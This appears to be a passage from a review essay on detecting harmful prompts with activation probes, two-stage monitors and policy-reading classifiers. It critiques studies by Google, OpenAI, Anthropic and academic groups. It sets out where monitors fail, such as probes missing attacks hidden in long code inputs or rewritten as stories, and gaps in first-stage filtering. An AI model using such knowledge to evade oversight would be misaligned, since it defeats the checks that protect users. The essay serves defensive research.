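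One of Li's replications supports this possibility. For each of ten harmful datasets, the activations for harmful and ordinary prompts began to diverge at nearly the same depth, in the middle layers. But the two kinds of prompts also differ in topic and style, so this doesn't show that the models were separating them by harm.

### Fifty-five harms and one direction

Shah and colleagues trained a separate probe on a model's activations for each of 55 harms and compared the probes' directions. If the model's representations of racial hate and employment scams had nothing in common, the probes for those two harms should point in unrelated directions.

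The researchers applied singular value decomposition to the directions of the 55 probes. This method finds the single direction that best accounts for a whole set of directions, then the next best, and so on. In every layer of Llama 3.1 8B except one, the first direction alone accounted for at least 95% of the total, so the 55 probes were almost parallel.

A general representation of harm could explain this result, but so could the training data. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful questions and ten Alpaca instructions, so any consistent difference in style between the two collections would push all 55 probes in the same direction.

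Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared part of length 5 and a separate part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The best single direction then accounts for (55 × 25 + 1) / (55 × 26), or 96%, of the total squared length. This figure is the same whether the shared part represents harm or a difference between questions and commands. A useful control would be to train 55 more probes on harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, written in the style of the harmful questions. If those probes were also nearly parallel, the result would be weak evidence of a general representation of harm.

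The probes' other results add to this doubt. Shah and colleagues clustered the probes' directions, but the clusters matched the dataset's own broad categories of harm only about as well as chance. They also deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%, so most of the information that separates harmful prompts from Alpaca also exists outside the original direction. This would happen if the two sets of prompts differed in many ways.

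The combined probes' test on HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems would have been weak evidence of a general representation of harm even with a perfect score, because a detector could get every example right by flagging everything that isn't arithmetic. Such a detector couldn't tell a question about gun laws from a request for a weapon.

Interventions gave mixed results. Deleting all 55 directions from Llama's activations raised the share of safe replies to harmful prompts only from 89% to 91%. Pushing Llama's activations away from the shared direction lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%, but in Qwen 2 7B the same jailbreak succeeded every time with or without the push. The shared direction may influence Llama's behaviour, but its safe replies don't seem to depend on it.

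### A single direction for each domain

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim from much more data in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They looked for the layer of a model where safe and unsafe prompts are easiest to separate, then trained a linear probe on it with a few hundred examples. With Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's F1 score was 99 out of 100 for finance, 79 to 83 for social media and 74 for ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech. The researchers conclude that a single direction only partly captures subtle harms.

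However, they trained a new probe for every domain and every language. A linear probe always reads a single direction, so the results show that one direction is often enough within finance or within law, but not that the direction is the same across domains. One could test this by applying the finance probe to hate speech without retraining it.

Ermellino and colleagues also describe an intervention as evidence that the direction has a causal role. They took prompts that a probe had correctly flagged, moved the prompts' activations against the probe's direction and gave the altered activations back to the same probe. The probe then classified almost all of them as safe, while equally large moves in random directions had little effect.

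This outcome follows from how a linear probe works. If the probe's weight vector has length 2 and a prompt scores 3, with anything below zero counted as safe, moving the prompt's activations 1.5 units against the probe's direction lowers the score to zero, and moving them any further makes the prompt count as safe. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's, so moving the same distance along it typically changes the score by only about 0.07. A probe for question marks would give the same result. A causal test has to pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and check whether the model's answer changes.

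### Hazard words behind a refusal

A model's activations may contain knowledge about a particular danger without containing a general representation of danger. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge about particular dangers in three small Qwen 1.5 models that had learned to refuse harmful requests.

The method translates the activations at a given layer into the 20 vocabulary items that best match them. A language model then judges whether each item is relevant to the request and whether it names a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. In one example, the model being studied refused to help with a deception, but "phishing" was among the items translated from its activations. When human annotators checked the relevance judgements, they confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms.

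Yang and colleagues compared two versions of each model. One received only safety training, while the other learned from 1,000 harmful answers before the same safety training. Both versions refused almost every request on HarmBench, but the version with the harmful history generally had more hazard words in its activations. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average difference was 0.106 words per 20-word list, or about one extra word in every nine lists. When the researchers later trained both versions on the same harmful examples, the one with the harmful history began to comply sooner.

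The difference is small, and with a simpler translation method it disappeared in the smallest model and shrank in the other two. Still, the experiment suggests that two models can refuse equally often but differ in what their activations contain.

Hazard words are of limited use to a detector. A request to write a phishing email and a request to train staff against phishing could both bring up the word "phishing", and all 800 test prompts concerned hazards, so they can't show whether the model represents the two requests differently. The words are also specific to each hazard, so "phishing" and "credentials" would not help a detector recognise a question about hiding skipped meals.

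### Harmfulness and refusal

Many of these experiments use refusal as a sign that a model represents a request as harmful, but a model can comply with a request it represents as harmful or refuse one it represents as harmless. Orgad and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, as showing that activations encode harmfulness and refusal in different directions.

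Their own interventions partly support this separation. Removing the weights for harmful answers left models able to refuse, and removing weights that support refusal left them able to produce harmful answers. But removing the refusal weights also impaired recognition. Llama called more harmless requests harmful, and Qwen missed more harmful ones. Removing a much larger set of refusal weights from Qwen 2.5 14B led it to write fluent but wrong explanations, in one case attributing the harm of "pirate software" to the phrase's ambiguity. The mechanisms for refusal and recognition are therefore distinct but not independent, even though they share very few weights.

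Confusing harm with refusal would be a serious problem for a detector of unseen hazards. On familiar hazards, the two nearly always occur together, because developers have trained the model to refuse exactly those requests. Refusal then acts like alarming phrasing in the toy detector, and harm occurs without it only on a hazard that the model hasn't learned to refuse.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of familiar harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, but only 20% of requests involving a new hazard. A probe that perfectly predicts whether the model will refuse, and detects nothing else, would have an AUC of 0.965 on the familiar hazards and 0.59 on the new one. It would also flag any harmless requests that the model refuses, such as the harmless questions with alarming words that Llama 2 refuses.

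If asked whether the teenager's question about how to live on one small meal a day suggested a risk, the model might well answer yes, because it has learned about eating disorders from ordinary text. But her question doesn't resemble the requests that models usually learn to refuse, so the model may offer a meal plan. A probe that detects whether the model recognizes a risk could catch her question, while one that detects refusal would miss it.

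Mishra and colleagues found that activations just before the reply track refusal, so the end of the user's message is probably a more reliable place to measure harmfulness. A developer can also test which of the two a probe tracks by collecting harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A probe that tracks harmfulness should score the harmful requests higher, while one that tracks refusal will score the harmless requests higher.

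## Monitors built for deployment and attempts to widen what they catch

Even if a language model represents harm in a general way, a monitor still has to detect it in real traffic, with little compute and few false alarms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all built monitors that use their models' activations. Most of their published results concern new formats rather than new hazards, because a company usually decides in advance which hazards to look for and then has to handle the many ways users can present them.

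### Google's probes for cyberattacks

The Gemini probes check only user input, and only for one hazard. That hazard is hard to detect because many legitimate questions resemble attacks, such as a student's question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, including harmless look-alikes of this kind. They tested the probes on three formats missing from training: very long inputs, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

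The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or word fragments), nearly all of them computer code. The researchers made the harmful ones by inserting an attack request before, after or inside similar code. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over the whole text, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in long inputs.

This failure happens because the probe averages its scores over every token in the prompt. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 80)/100, or 1.2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same attack leaves the average at almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

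An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it spreads those weights over the whole input, so a long stretch of harmless code can still outweigh the attack. Google's preferred design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In the example, a window inside the attack averages 10 however long the prompt is. However, a long input contains hundreds of thousands of windows, and any of them can cause a false alarm. One simpler probe that keeps the highest running average missed only 2% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of harmless long inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

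| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Ten-token windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 0.7% |

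Training on long inputs and switching the probe to a window design worked about equally well, but training on long inputs cost 22 times as much because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The window design needed only short training examples, so the activations must already have contained the evidence of an attack.

Attacks in the other formats were harder to detect. The window design missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though the probes had trained on multi-turn conversations. Every probe had this training, so the results don't show how much it helped. The window design also missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 2% of the known jailbreaks, although neither format appeared in training. A low error rate on one new format therefore does not reliably predict a low error rate on another.

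Kramár and colleagues had anticipated all these shifts. They chose the training formats, built a test set for each of the others, and designed the window probe because they expected long inputs to cause problems. The hazard in every test was a cyberattack, so the results can't show whether the probe would react to a request for a poison.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A monitor could instead look for something broader than a single hazard. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, including both requests for help with a crime and a patient's question about a drug. The teenager's question about living on one small meal a day would probably count, even if nobody had thought of eating disorders when writing the definition.

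They generated the training data with GPT-4o. Their first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they had the model invent situations and then write several messages for each, varying the tone, length, style and language. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label too easily from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The six test sets were very different from this training data. They included doctors' notes, conversations about mental health, attempts to provoke harmful replies, and requests to a model that uses software tools. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B had a mean AUC above 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. The probe needed about a millionth as much computation, assuming Llama was already processing the conversation.

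This is among the better results for a probe on unfamiliar data, perhaps partly because the target is broad. But the researchers did not leave any type of danger out of training, and the generated situations covered many domains, so the test sets may not contain an unseen hazard. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. The researchers also discarded examples that GPT-4o rated as borderline, which makes the test easier than real traffic.

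The probe still reacted to some individual words. It flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also missed some prompts that used ethical language for unethical purposes, such as advocating "responsible money laundering".

Adding only 32 labelled examples from the test sources to the training data improved the probe noticeably, but a new hazard has no labelled examples when it first appears. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that developers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor, and that the monitor will not cover concepts they overlook.

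A broad target also creates more work because most high-stakes conversations are legitimate. An operator can't block them all and needs a second check to find the harmful ones.

### Two-stage monitors in use

The large companies combine a probe with a slower detector. Google's version uses the probe's score alone when it is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

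Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic found that the two catch partly different things, and together they add about 1% to the cost of running Claude. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, notes that Anthropic's probe uses all of the model's layers and covers replies as well as requests, while Google's uses one layer and covers only requests. Anthropic's probe also targets hazards that the company chose beforehand, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

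OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in 2026. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the reply while another model checks it. OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for the company's next model as building on this system.

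OpenAI's two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of deliberately difficult biological examples and 80.6% of deliberately difficult cyber examples. These figures don't include false alarms. OpenAI also worked with outside experts on four scenarios involving novel biological threats, then had testers attempt six related tasks. Its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. This is the closest any of these companies comes to testing for an unforeseen danger, but specialists had to imagine the threats first, and all of them were biological, a category OpenAI had already built its monitor to cover.

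People who know that a monitor exists may also deliberately write requests to evade it.

### Asking the model to classify the message first

Statistical corrections to a probe's training barely improved its results on new datasets, and detectors that flag anything unusual also flag unusual but harmless requests. David and Fomin instead changed the activations that the probe receives by adding an instruction to classify the user's message. The system processes the instruction, takes the probe's reading and then discards the instruction, so the model's reply to the user stays the same. The instruction is 29 tokens long, so it adds very little computation.

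As described earlier, adding the instruction raised AUC on left-out datasets, even with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". David and Fomin also examined whether malicious prompts from different datasets produce similar activations. They trained probes on Gemma and tested them on a source left out of training. The AUC was 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it.

A simple example shows what might have changed. Suppose malicious prompts from one dataset differ from harmless ones mainly along a horizontal direction in activation space, and those from another dataset mainly along a vertical one. A probe trained on the first dataset measures horizontal position, so it is almost useless on the second. If the instruction moves both differences towards the same diagonal, a probe trained on either dataset will work on the other.

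However, the shared direction may not represent harm. The model isn't told what "A" and "B" mean, so the probe's score gets its meaning entirely from the labelled training examples. As with Fomin's earlier probes, the direction could represent attempts to manipulate a model, which the teenager's question doesn't involve. The tests also compared every dataset's malicious prompts with the same pool of harmless ones, so differences in style between collections could still have helped the probe tell them apart.

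The effects of other instructions are hard to explain if the method works by drawing attention to harm. Asking for a classification by length, which is unrelated to safety, raised AUC by 3.1 points on Gemma and lowered it by 1.6 on Llama. Better alignment between datasets can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama had a transfer AUC of 0.93 without any instruction and still gained the most from adding one. The method's readings seem to transfer better between datasets, but finding out what they measure would require a test with matched harmful and harmless requests.

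### Choosing and combining layers

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a detector that combines information from all of a model's layers. It first trains a separate linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. It then keeps the activations with the largest remaining weights, gives more influence to layers whose probes did well on validation data, and passes the combined result to a small neural network.

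On seven safety benchmarks, SIREN averaged an F1 of 86.7 out of 100 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A specialised safety model built from the same Qwen model scored 83.4, and the best single-layer probe scored about 79. SIREN had trained on the training portion of all seven benchmarks, which gave it an advantage over the specialised model. SIREN used about a quarter as much computation as the specialised model because it doesn't generate a written answer.

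Jiao and colleagues then tested SIREN on the written reasoning that three other models produced in response to harmful prompts. SIREN had not been trained on such text, but its larger version outscored the specialised safety models by an average of 11.2 points. SIREN could also flag harmful text while a model was still writing it. The researchers suggest that it draws on universal concepts of harmfulness that language models acquire in pretraining. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it changed the source and format of the text but did not hold out any hazard from training, and it used only the labels "harmful" and "safe". SIREN also averages activations over the whole text, so it might fail on very long inputs, as Google's averaging probe did.

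Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, chose a single layer by how little it depends on language. For each layer, they computed

score = average similarity of a sentence and its translation − average similarity of unrelated sentences in the two languages

If translations have an average similarity of 0.8 and unrelated pairs 0.3, the layer scores 0.5. A high score means the layer represents a sentence's meaning more than the language it is in. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was the 57th of 81. Verma and colleagues then trained a small classifier on that layer, using safety examples in about half of 73 languages, 20 of them ciphers. Average accuracy was 86% across the natural languages and 73% across the ciphers. They used the same method to choose layers that represent an image similarly to its caption, or a recording similarly to its transcript, and reached 88% accuracy on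 images and 93% on audio.

Some of these figures probably come from test sets with few or no harmless examples. On four of the six multilingual test sets, a detector that rarely flags anything was right less than 1% of the time, so nearly all the prompts must be harmful. OMNIGUARD's accuracy was about 94% on those four, but on the two sets that mix toxic and harmless text, it was about 69% for Thai and 73% for Ukrainian.

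Neither SIREN nor OMNIGUARD was tested on a hazard left out of training. OMNIGUARD's method could reasonably help a fraud detector recognise fraud in Polish or in a photograph of a letter, because the meaning stays the same. A question about hiding skipped meals differs in meaning from fraud, and a layer that represents meaning accurately will represent that difference.

### Giving the detector a written policy

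A language model can receive a written policy with each message and judge whether the message breaks it, instead of learning from labelled examples. To add a hazard, the operator only has to write a description of it.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested this by treating toxic comments as a new category. Llama 3 8B received a prompt with labelled examples of spam and negative film reviews, along with harmless texts, but no toxic comments. With enough of these examples, the model blocked over 98% of toxic comments. Adding a definition of toxicity or one or two toxic examples helped when the prompt contained few other examples, but the definition made little difference once there were 16 or more.

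Toxicity was new only to the prompt, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation to a new hazard than it looks. Llama's pretraining data certainly included toxic language, and developers routinely train chat models to avoid it. Toxic comments and bad reviews also share a negative tone, so the model may have blocked anything that sounded hostile. The 98% doesn't account for false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a main weakness of their method. Because the model did so well without a definition, the experiment is only weak evidence that a definition would be enough for a less familiar hazard.

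Performance also fell on ordinary social media posts. With 48 examples in the prompt, F1 for all three kinds of harmful text was 88.7 on the standard datasets and 79.5 on posts from the network Mastodon. The Mastodon score rose to 87.5 when the examples were labelled Mastodon posts with a reason for each label. The written policy therefore made retraining unnecessary, but the detector still benefited from examples of the kind of text it would classify in use.

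Other studies suggest that detectors don't automatically follow new rules well. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that the image detector LlavaGuard, trained on varied policies but always with the same list of categories, could not recognise harms outside that list. When *UniGuard* added policies from one benchmark's training data, the score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but scores on two other benchmarks improved only slightly. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) gave two models written rules and similar past decisions. The past decisions generally helped one model distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones, but often changed only how many posts the other flagged.

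Reading a policy also takes longer than running a probe. *LPG* (2026) reports that detectors that write out their reasoning about a policy are more than ten times slower, and proposes doing the reasoning in the model's internal activations instead. The table compares what a developer would have to do to make each type of detector cover disordered eating.

| Detector | What the developer adds | Work for each message |
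|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder with prototypes | examples, then a new prototype or retraining | one run of a small encoder |
| Probe | examples, then retraining of the probe | almost none beyond the model's own |
| Policy-reading model | a written description | one run of a language model |
| Policy-reading model that writes out its reasoning | a written description | a much longer run |

Adding a new prototype is quick, but after class collapse the encoder may not separate questions about disordered eating from harmless questions about food. A model that reads the policy has an advantage over an encoder trained only to distinguish safe from unsafe, because it can use what it learned about eating disorders in pretraining.

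### Hazards that nobody has described

Someone still has to write the description. A policy that covers only fraud, hate and weapons does not direct the model to flag the teenager's question, even if the model would identify the danger when asked about it. A policy assembled from the taxonomies that Egal and Taskin searched would also omit a child's disclosure that somebody is hurting her.

An operator could add a general rule, such as "flag anything that could seriously harm the user or someone else". The operator would not have to foresee particular hazards, but detection would depend on what the model classifies as harmful, and there would probably be more false alarms on medical questions, crime fiction and security research. The high-stakes probe involves a similar trade-off, because its broad definition covers more dangers but also many legitimate conversations.

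A better policy may also have little or no effect in a two-stage monitor, because the model that applies the policy receives only the messages that the first stage passes on. Suppose users send 1,000 messages involving a new hazard, and a first-stage probe trained on other hazards passes on 10% of them. If the second-stage model catches 95% of those, the system catches 95 of the 1,000. Even a perfect policy would raise that to only 100. In OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6, the first stage looks for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so adding eating disorders to the second stage's policy would do little unless the first stage changed too.

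The operator could also send a random sample of all traffic to the policy-reading model to check against a broad rule. A 1% sample would include only about ten of the 1,000 messages, but they might be enough for someone to notice the new hazard and describe it.
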